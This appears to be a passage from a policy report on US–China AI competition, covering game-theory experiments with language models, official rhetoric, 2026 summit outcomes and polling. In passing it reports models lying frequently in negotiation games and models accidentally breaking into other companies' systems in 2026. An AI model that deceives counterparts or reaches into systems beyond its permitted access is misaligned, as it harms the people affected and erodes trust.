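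Zhu and colleagues added prompts that made each model track what the other side seemed to want and plan its next move. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86, and GPT-5, already near the maximum, to 97. This resembles the finding that people see more mutual gains after thinking about others' priorities. The weaker models could also have lost value through bad arithmetic or poor planning, so their improvement doesn't prove that they had assumed a fixed pie. Thompson and Hastie had asked people what they thought the other side wanted, but Zhu and colleagues didn't ask the models.

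Training can teach a model to find trades that benefit both sides. In an example from *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), two models divide three books, a hat and two balls. For the first model, each book and ball is worth 2 and the hat is worth nothing. For the second, the hat is worth 6, each ball is worth 2 and the books are worth nothing. If the first takes the books, the second takes the hat, and each takes a ball, both get 8. After several rounds of training, the model had learned to give up items worth less to it for items worth more.

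When one side's gain is the other's loss, negotiators risk conceding too much. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people bargaining over a single price settled at the midpoint, $230,000, while two small OpenAI models drifted to the seller's minimum of $225,000 whether they were buying or selling.

### Models as advisers and negotiators

In one of Cobben and colleagues' stories, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, so a minister could get opposite advice on the same facts depending on which company's model they consulted. The benchmark counts accepting limits as correct because it is best for the two countries together, but in a prisoner's dilemma a rival can exploit that choice. When Cobben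 and colleagues paired different models, results were 6 points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

An official could check how much a model's advice depends on presentation by asking the same question several times: with and without the word "race", with the payoffs written out, and with the two countries' names swapped. If the recommendation changes when only the wording has, it deserves little weight. The language of the prompt may matter too. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a public goods game often collapsed faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese than when they were in English, so American and Chinese officials writing in their own languages might get different advice from the same model.

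For models that negotiate on someone's behalf, the rules around them may matter as much as the wording. When Cobben and colleagues told models that a trusted mediator had recommended an action to each side, the share of choices that were best for both rose by 31 percentage points. But promises backfired in the game of chicken. When each model received a promise that the other would swerve, it often drove straight, and the crash rate rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with non-binding messages and 38 percent with contracts. Zhu and colleagues also found that models lied often, at rates of about 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, which would be a problem in talks about verification.

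In nearly all these experiments, the model makes the move itself, in a few minutes and with nothing of its own at stake. A government consulting a model would also have analysts, intelligence reports and time to ask the model again, and could ignore its answer. Experiments with officials would be needed to find out how much a model's advice would change their decisions.

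## How officials and experts in the United States and China describe the contest

American officials usually describe AI competition with China as a race their country must win. Chinese officials more often talk about cooperation and human control. Officials may choose such words to suit an audience, so it helps to compare what they say with what each government does.

### How "race" became the usual word in Washington

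In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history from the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing a race from that plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators questioning him about a Facebook data scandal that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors". Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited the same threat when they asked for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

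In *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (2018), Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding warned Americans against zero-sum thinking about China and AI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, published the same year, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race could make it harder to discuss how to develop AI responsibly, even if nobody raced. A real race could lead developers to neglect safety, whoever won. The winner could also misuse its power.

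Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. In 2021 the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. It also wanted China and Russia to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, a proposal that makes sense only if the rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents.

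In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against these controls, people worried about AI safety had popularised the idea of limiting access to computing power, at first to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. Officials then applied it to China. (Transformer says the 2022 rules also covered the weights of AI models, the numbers that training produces. The government added those only in January 2025, in a rule that the Trump administration withdrew that May.)

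Dario Amodei's views changed similarly. The Cairo Review quotes his 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 he wanted the United States to win that race, and in September 2026 he called for slowing down.

On January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. According to its first line, the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

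The Biden and Trump administrations both talked about winning, but they meant different things by it. Many Biden officials thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China. Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. For David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China for a 25 percent fee. The July plan draws on both approaches, promoting American AI exports while proposing stricter enforcement of the chip controls.

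This difference can change which game the two sides are playing. In the RAND game with prizes of 10 and 2, the gain from racing alone was 2, so a catastrophe cost of 1 made the game a prisoner's dilemma. If coming second only means selling less technology, the second prize might be 8. The gain from racing alone is then 0.25 × (10 − 8) = 0.5, and the same catastrophe cost makes the game a stag hunt. Someone who defines victory as market share therefore has a much weaker case for taking catastrophic risks to win.

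### What companies gained from the word

AI companies and investors have cited the race with China when seeking government money and lighter regulation. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website attacking a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data.

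These examples don't show that the race is imaginary, since a company can profit from a warning that is true. Companies with opposite interests also make the same appeal. Anthropic has argued that the United States needs strict chip controls to stay ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued that the United States wins by selling them. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

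In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024), Grace Werner objects to the zero-sum framing because of its effect on China. She agrees that AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead. But she argues that if Chinese leaders come to believe the country in second place faces permanent subjugation, they have good reason to race too, or to stop American progress by attacking Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. As evidence of a feedback loop, she cites the $47.5 billion semiconductor fund that China announced in May 2024, after the American export controls. It was China's third such fund in a decade, though, so China might well have created it anyway.

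Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which argues that the story of two countries racing for a decisive strategic advantage misrepresents what China is doing, but could come true if enough people believe it. An article in Transformer reaches much the same conclusion, but it isn't independent support because it draws on a forthcoming paper that he co-wrote. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported CSET and RAND, two of the organisations it says shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

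### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials have used competitive language too. The State Council's 2017 plan calls AI a new focus of international competition. Since then, the government has written more about using AI throughout the economy. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The publication Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", wording that does not suggest a crash programme.

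On July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Sacks of New America, who was in Shanghai that week, recalls a Chinese participant saying that the first line of the American plan made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it is an example of how calling AI development a race can weaken the people on the other side who most want to cooperate.

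Offering cooperation can also be a way to compete. A new international body would give China more influence over AI rules, especially among developing countries that fear being left out. A country some months behind also has more to gain from a joint slowdown than the leader does, so Chinese calls for restraint are not strong evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

Chinese scholars have criticised the race narrative at more length than officials have. Xiao's May 2026 paper, *Beyond the AI Race*, makes three objections. First, AI development still depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source software that cross borders, so treating it as zero-sum is misleading. Second, a race rewards speed over safety and makes sharing information politically risky. Third, people who believe that one side's gain is the other's loss will see even their rival's precautions as hostile.

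Xiao Qian, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also warns that even if nobody is racing, a country harmed by a malfunctioning AI system may think that the other country attacked it. In 2026, OpenAI's models accidentally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that could ask OpenAI what had happened. If the models had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide quickly whether to believe that it was a mistake.

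Xiao thinks a grand bargain is unrealistic while trust is so low, and proposes smaller steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises, an agreed vocabulary and a way to communicate about AI incidents. These steps are meant to separate managing risks from competing over capabilities. That will be easier for some risks than others, because the two governments can warn each other about a runaway program without either falling behind, whereas any agreement to slow down would affect the competition.

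### Whether conduct matches the words

China doesn't seem to be sprinting towards AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sees the government's AI policy as a practical attempt to meet economic, political and social goals within about five years. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Private spending is also smaller than in the United States. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because China has large companies too. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, and its chief executive has spoken of pursuing AGI.

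It's hard to tell whether China is holding back because it wants to or because it has to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that putting everything into computing power would make little sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. On that account, Chinese restraint is partly a result of American export controls and might not outlast them. Americans who support the controls and Americans who think China never wanted to race can therefore both cite China's modest spending as evidence.

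China's behaviour when it can buy better chips is more informative. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip they could get under licence, because China was building up its own chip industry. The low orders suggest that China isn't desperate to reach AGI first, since a country that was would presumably buy every chip it could. But a country preparing for a long rivalry in which it can't rely on American suppliers would probably also order few.

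American conduct doesn't fit a zero-sum contest very well either. The Trump administration has sold China some advanced chips, restricted others and held talks on AI safety. A government that saw every Chinese gain as an American loss would not sell China any advanced chips, whatever fee it could charge. The administration's conduct looks more like the mixed-motive bargaining that Schelling described than like the contest in its slogan.

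### Stag hunters and sceptics

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong, philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, compare AI competition to a stag hunt. They say that a race is typically for something that only one side can enjoy but that neither can keep from the other, whereas AI can be withheld but both sides can enjoy it. OpenAI can refuse to serve Chinese users, but one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it, and anyone can run DeepSeek's open models. The "stag" is avoiding dangerous mistakes together and sharing the gains from commerce.

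Babic and Wong are right that countries can share most of the benefits of AI. But the loser also shares in those benefits in the RAND game, and that game is a stag hunt only if a country that races while its rival holds back loses more than it gains. Babic and Wong don't show that it would. They also leave out military advantage and prestige, the parts of the contest that countries can't share.

Bill Drexel, now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, is at the other end of the debate. In *Promethean Rivalry*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he accepts that the dangers of AI call for cooperation between the superpowers but thinks the two countries are unlikely to achieve much of it. He sees limited prospects for serious agreements on autonomous weapons, state surveillance, genetic engineering or catastrophic accidents. He thinks the greatest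 catastrophic risk probably comes from China's poor safety culture, so getting other countries to adopt American AI may do more good than pursuing narrow safety agreements with China. He adds that American warnings about human extinction alienate developing countries, which suspect that safety rules will hold them back.

Drexel also thinks near-equality between the two countries is dangerous, because it would lead to a race to the bottom. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, since a leader with a tiny lead has to cut safety to keep it. Drexel wants the United States to get as far ahead as possible. But China would have to respond, and a laggard with little chance of winning safely may take greater risks. It is also not obvious that American developers are more careful. The publicly known break-ins of 2026 involved models from American companies, though American companies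 may also be more likely to disclose such accidents.

Still, Drexel recommends more diplomacy with China on military AI and nuclear command, and discreet diplomacy on AI safety. So he agrees with Babic and Wong that the two countries share dangers. He disagrees with them mainly about how likely China is to keep a bargain, which in a stag hunt decides whether cooperating is wise.

Surveys of officials could help, but good ones are scarce. Sheehan and his colleague Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar report that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning the AI race. That suggests the idea is common there, but those officials aren't a survey sample, and people can ask who is winning without thinking that the loser gets nothing. The usual surveys of AI researchers don't fill the gap either. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, covered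 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Their answers help in estimating how much both countries could lose in a shared catastrophe, but not in judging whether China would hold back if the United States did.

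### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

President Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. At the end of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two presidents had not reached a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. A few hours later, the White House published a fact sheet that listed a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed both the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

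The two accounts match closely except in their vocabulary. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", by which he means AI in general. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use his term. The Chinese list doesn't use it. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions:

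| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Its subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Communication channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Two governments that can't agree on what to call the technology may also disagree about what counts as an incident, though the difference in terms may be harmless. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel also helps only if the officials using it know what happened. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese network, the US government would first have to find out from the company whether it was an accident.

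Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. They discussed superintelligence without defining it and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

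Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's official account reports no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article attributes this to Xi alone and doesn't mention military AI.

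That leaves Bessent's interview as the main evidence of what the two presidents agreed to. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would break the first rule but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

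Even a purely spoken understanding to keep humans in charge could have some value. Neither government wants a machine to start a war, so each has its own reason to follow the understanding if it expects the other to do the same. The understanding would be weaker in a crisis, when a government might fear that waiting for a human decision would let its rival strike first.

Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement, a position close to Xiao's proposal to separate risks from rivalry. The rivalry continued in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

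The published results of the two meetings cover communication about accidents and, if Bessent is right, the military use of AI. They don't limit how fast either country develops AI, or provide for inspections that could show one side that the other was holding back. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs were already on the agenda.

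## What the public wants, a lead over China or safer AI

An American president could more easily sign and keep an agreement to slow AI development if voters wanted one. In 2026 polls, most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and more safely, and many also want their country to stay ahead of China. The number who would give up one for the other depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

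### Fear of AI and fear of falling behind

In a Politico poll of September 2026, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They nevertheless split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). President Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

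Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, breaks down other answers by vote in what appears to be the same poll, which covered more than 2,000 adults:

| | Harris voters | Trump voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity** | 70% | 60% |
| **AI development should pause** | 58% | 44% |
| **Development should continue because of the benefits** | 28% | 40% |

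Even among Trump voters, slightly more wanted to pause than to continue. But the question about pausing, as Landymore describes it, did not mention China.

Republicans seem almost as willing as Democrats to say that a disaster could happen, but much less willing to go further and call the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious in a poll of September 18–21.

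Many people also have no settled view. In the Chicago Council's survey of July 10–21 (El Baz and Bach, 2026, *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*), 40 percent said they didn't know enough to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, 39 percent thought the benefits were not worth the risks, and 21 percent thought they were. People who form a view while answering are likely to be influenced more by the question's wording.

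### How many people want a pause

Three polls from September 2026 asked about halting AI development, and the share in favour ranged from 30 percent to more than two thirds.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47 percent wanted the companies to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules. More than two thirds supported it, according to the news site Common Dreams.

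All three figures could be accurate for the same public. Someone who wants AI to slow down but not stop will choose "slow down" if a poll offers it. If the only options are pausing and continuing, the same person may choose pausing. They may also support a bill that seems better than nothing.

Questions that mention no tradeoff get the largest majorities. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82 percent said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show it was controllable. These were agree-or-disagree questions, and some people agree with whatever they hear. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) guarded against this by asking people to rate both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development"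 and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support".

Support for safety rules also stays high when the only drawback is slower development. Quinnipiac found 86 percent in favour of requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9 percent against. A 2025 Gallup survey, cited in a memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), found 80 percent in favour of safety rules on similar terms. The results are less consistent when pollsters mention losing the lead to China.

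### Choosing between safety and the lead

Several pollsters have made people choose between a lead over China and safer AI. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll that offered a choice between a careful approach that would manage risks to the United States and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. RMG Research, in a poll published by Napolitan News (2026), asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might let a country like China become the world leader. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a poll in which his firm, Change Research, asked about stricter rules that might give China the lead.

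| Poll | Respondents | For caution | For the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Fox News, December 2025** | Registered voters | About 80% | About 20% |
| **RMG Research, March 9–10, 2026** | 1,000 registered voters | 43% | 33% |
| **Change Research, April 3–7, 2026** | 2,702 registered voters | A majority | A minority |
| **Politico, September 2026** | Over 2,000 adults | Split | Split |

The Fox News question mentioned no downside to caution, so respondents could choose it and still expect the United States to stay ahead. The other three polls presented falling behind as a possible result of caution, and a smaller share of respondents chose it. RMG's figure is lower partly because 23 percent were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, 57 percent thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, which is in line with the majority Change Research found.

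The polls also differ in their dates and samples, so wording may not explain all of the difference in their results. But the Politico poll came last, after a summer of AI accidents that should have made people more cautious, and it still found less support for caution than the Fox News poll did.

A voter can want a slowdown and also refuse to fall behind China without being inconsistent. In the RAND game with a catastrophe cost of 5, a country got 6 if both countries held back, 1 if both raced, and −1 if only its rival raced. A voter with those payoffs would say yes if a pollster asked whether both countries should slow down, because 6 is better than 1, but no if asked whether the United States should slow down while China races on, because −1 is worse than 1.

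Suppose 25 percent of voters would slow down whatever China did, 45 percent would slow down only if China did too, and 30 percent would race regardless. In a poll, 70 percent would favour slowing down together with China, and 25 percent would favour slowing down alone. If the question didn't mention China, support could be anywhere from 25 to 70 percent, depending on what the 45 percent assumed China would do.

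Forced-choice questions build in more zero-sum thinking than the other usual poll formats. They leave out the possibility that both countries slow down, so any American precaution looks like a gain for China. That may be fair if China would race no matter what, but then the pollster has made that assumption for the respondent. One AP-NORC respondent, a science teacher in Utah, rejects the assumption in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), where she objects to the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

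People who choose caution even if it means losing the lead are harder to explain with the RAND game, where one side can't reduce the danger by holding back alone. They may think it can, as in Roussel's model, or they may not value the lead much. Some may doubt that regulation would make the United States lose its lead.

Adding a middle option can also change the result. In an earlier AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, the most popular choice by far was a third option, developing AI with guardrails.

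### Rating each goal separately

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24–28 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Respondents also rated goals one at a time, so they didn't have to give up one for another. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

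This shows that human control has broader support than competing with China, but it doesn't show which one people would choose if the two conflicted. In Change Research's March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow down China's AI.

The answer options also matter in a June 2026 survey, in which Pew Research Center asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Seventy-seven percent said it was at least somewhat important: 22 percent said extremely, 21 percent very and 34 percent somewhat. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said extremely or very important.

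A month earlier, YouGov had asked 1,000 registered voters about "winning the AI race" for the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), and only 50 percent called it very or somewhat important. (American Compass gives 54 percent in its summary, but 50 in its chart and text.) American Compass is a think tank that wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, yet its survey is unusual in letting people reject the idea of a race:

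| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Very important** | 32% | 21% | 49% |
| **Somewhat important** | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| **Not important** | 10% | 14% | 4% |
| **AI is not a race** | 25% | 35% | 19% |
| **Not sure** | 15% | 12% | 13% |

The extra options could explain most of the difference between Pew's 77 percent and YouGov's 50 percent. Among the 60 percent of YouGov respondents who gave a level of importance, 83 percent called winning at least somewhat important. Many people who call the lead "somewhat important" may therefore be willing to drop the idea of a race when offered an alternative.

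The full wording of that alternative was "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress". It is the closest thing in these polls to a direct measure of positive-sum belief, but it combines two claims. Someone who thinks the countries are racing towards a shared disaster would agree with neither, and would have to answer that winning was not important.

Some survey questions presuppose an AI race. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked respondents to rate the impact that "losing an AI race" would have on society, from negligible to catastrophic. It also asked them to estimate the chance that an AI arms race would lead to war between the United States and China, which both countries could lose.

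People can want a lead over China without believing that the competition is zero-sum. American Compass asked the 909 people who opposed selling China some or all AI chips which argument they found most convincing. One argument was that the countries were in a race and that "Anything we sell to China helps them and hurts us." Only 17 percent of those who wanted a total ban and 18 percent of those who wanted a partial ban chose it. Among supporters of a total ban, 44 percent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government. Each person could pick only one argument, so some who chose a different one may also have agreed with the zero-sum argument.

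Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents. A voter who fears Chinese hackers more than autonomous AI agents may regard a lead over China as a safety measure and see no conflict between the two. If so, a poll question that forces a choice between safety and a lead will misrepresent that voter's view whichever answer they give.

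RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly agrees with the White House that the country is in a race for AI dominance. Its respondents rated the importance of American dominance from 0 to 10. People could give a high rating whether they agreed with the White House's slogan or wanted verified limits on both countries. Comparing the public with officials would require asking both the same question, which none of these polls did.

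### Questions that offer cooperation

None of the polls from late 2026 described here included the obvious question of whether the United States should slow down if China verifiably did the same. The closest evidence is about relations with China in general.

In its July survey, the Chicago Council asked Americans to choose between friendly cooperation with China and actively limiting the growth of its power. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that 57 percent chose cooperation and 40 percent chose limiting China's power. Among Republicans, 63 percent of those who support Trump's MAGA movement chose limiting China's power, while 57 percent of the others chose cooperation. American Compass found that 66 percent favoured Trump seeking a deal for more economic cooperation and 12 percent favoured a harder line.

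In the same survey, 58 percent wanted to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China. Since 66 percent wanted the deal, at least 24 percent must have wanted both. Those respondents apparently see the relationship as Schelling saw most conflicts, with some things to fight over and others to bargain about. The overlap also means that general support for cooperation doesn't necessarily mean support for an AI agreement.

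The Chicago Council and the Brookings Institution surveyed Americans about the balance of power from September 25 to October 5, and Brookings published the results in *How do Americans see China?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* reports that people across the political spectrum called avoiding war with China very important and believed that China wants to replace the United States as the dominant power. Most Democrats thought cooperation on shared problems such as arms control was very important, while Republicans were uncomfortable with China even equalling American power.

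That discomfort could come from a concern for rank or from fear of what an equal China would do. Inspections under an AI agreement could reduce the fear, but they would not satisfy people who dislike being equal.

Some survey questions about AI do imply restraint by everyone. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* reports support for "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train smarter-than-human AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly three quarters of American adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development. International scientific organisations were among their top choices to decide how development should proceed. But a respondent can support a global ban without believing that China would obey it.

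Pollsters would learn much more by asking whether the United States should slow down if inspectors confirm that China has, and whether it should slow down if China has not. People who answer yes to the first question and no to the second are the stag hunters, who would slow down only if China does. A third question, about how they think most Chinese people would answer, would test whether Americans overestimate how zero-sum Chinese views are.

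### Testing arguments about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults for GovAI, a research centre then based at Oxford. To test whether messages changed opinions, they randomly assigned different groups to read a nationalist argument, information about the risks of a US–China AI arms race, or a message about AI's threat to all humanity.

Support was mixed for investing more in military AI and for cooperating with China to avoid an arms race. Reading about the risks slightly reduced support for military investment. Neither the nationalist message nor the one about humanity had a detectable effect. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people warning about the dangers of an arms race have to explain the trade-offs between policies.

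The result suggests that slogans on either side sway people less than a description of what racing could lead to. But the experiment took place before ChatGPT was released and before the nationalist argument became official American policy.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* also called for experiments on how accurate information about each country's capabilities affects opinion. Such experiments would be useful now, since far more Americans think China is ahead than think the United States is. Roberts and Davidai's experiments suggest that hearing about an American lead could make people see relations with China as less zero-sum. But people who learn that their country has a lead may become keener to protect it. The polls above also don't isolate the effect of the word "race", because their questions differ in too many other ways. To measure it, a pollster would have to ask two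 random halves of a sample the same question, with the word for one half and without it for the other.

### Opinion in China and other countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured preferences for different kinds of AI regulation in seven countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation to national regulation. The exceptions were the two countries whose agreement matters most. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

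Preferring national rules doesn't mean that people in China want to race, because such rules can be strict. People may also prefer them because they trust their own government more than a foreign one. Across the study, those who saw AI as riskier leaned more towards safety over innovation.

The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, published a survey of students at elite Chinese universities that asked more directly about cooperation. About 61 percent thought China and the United States had to cooperate for AI to be developed safely. Yet 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and respondents ranked it last among possible causes of human extinction. In the terms of the RAND game, many of them might favour cooperation but rate the harm from a catastrophe as quite low, which would make them less willing to give up much to cooperate. These students are also a small and unusual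 part of the population.

Other surveys in China are about rivalry in general. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* compares surveys from 2025 in which 90 percent of Chinese and 60 percent of American respondents wanted their country to play an active part in world affairs. This is different from wanting first place, because two countries can both play an active part. According to China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity*, Chinese respondents' rating of their feelings towards the United States fell from 37 to 34 out of 100 in the second half of 2025. In July 2026, Americans gave China 39, up from 26 two years earlier.

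Polls in China call for more caution than polls elsewhere. Foreign organisations have to work through licensed Chinese firms, which limits what they can ask, and respondents may worry about who will see their answers. In experiments published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that over 90 percent of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. The figure fell to between 50 and 70 percent when the researchers used a method that hid each person's answer.

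Questions about AI are probably less sensitive than questions about the Party, but the government has a known position on AI. It wants China to lead the field by 2030 and also calls for international cooperation and human control of AI. A respondent who only wanted to give a safe answer could therefore endorse both leadership and cooperation, and a pollster could not tell that answer from a sincere one.
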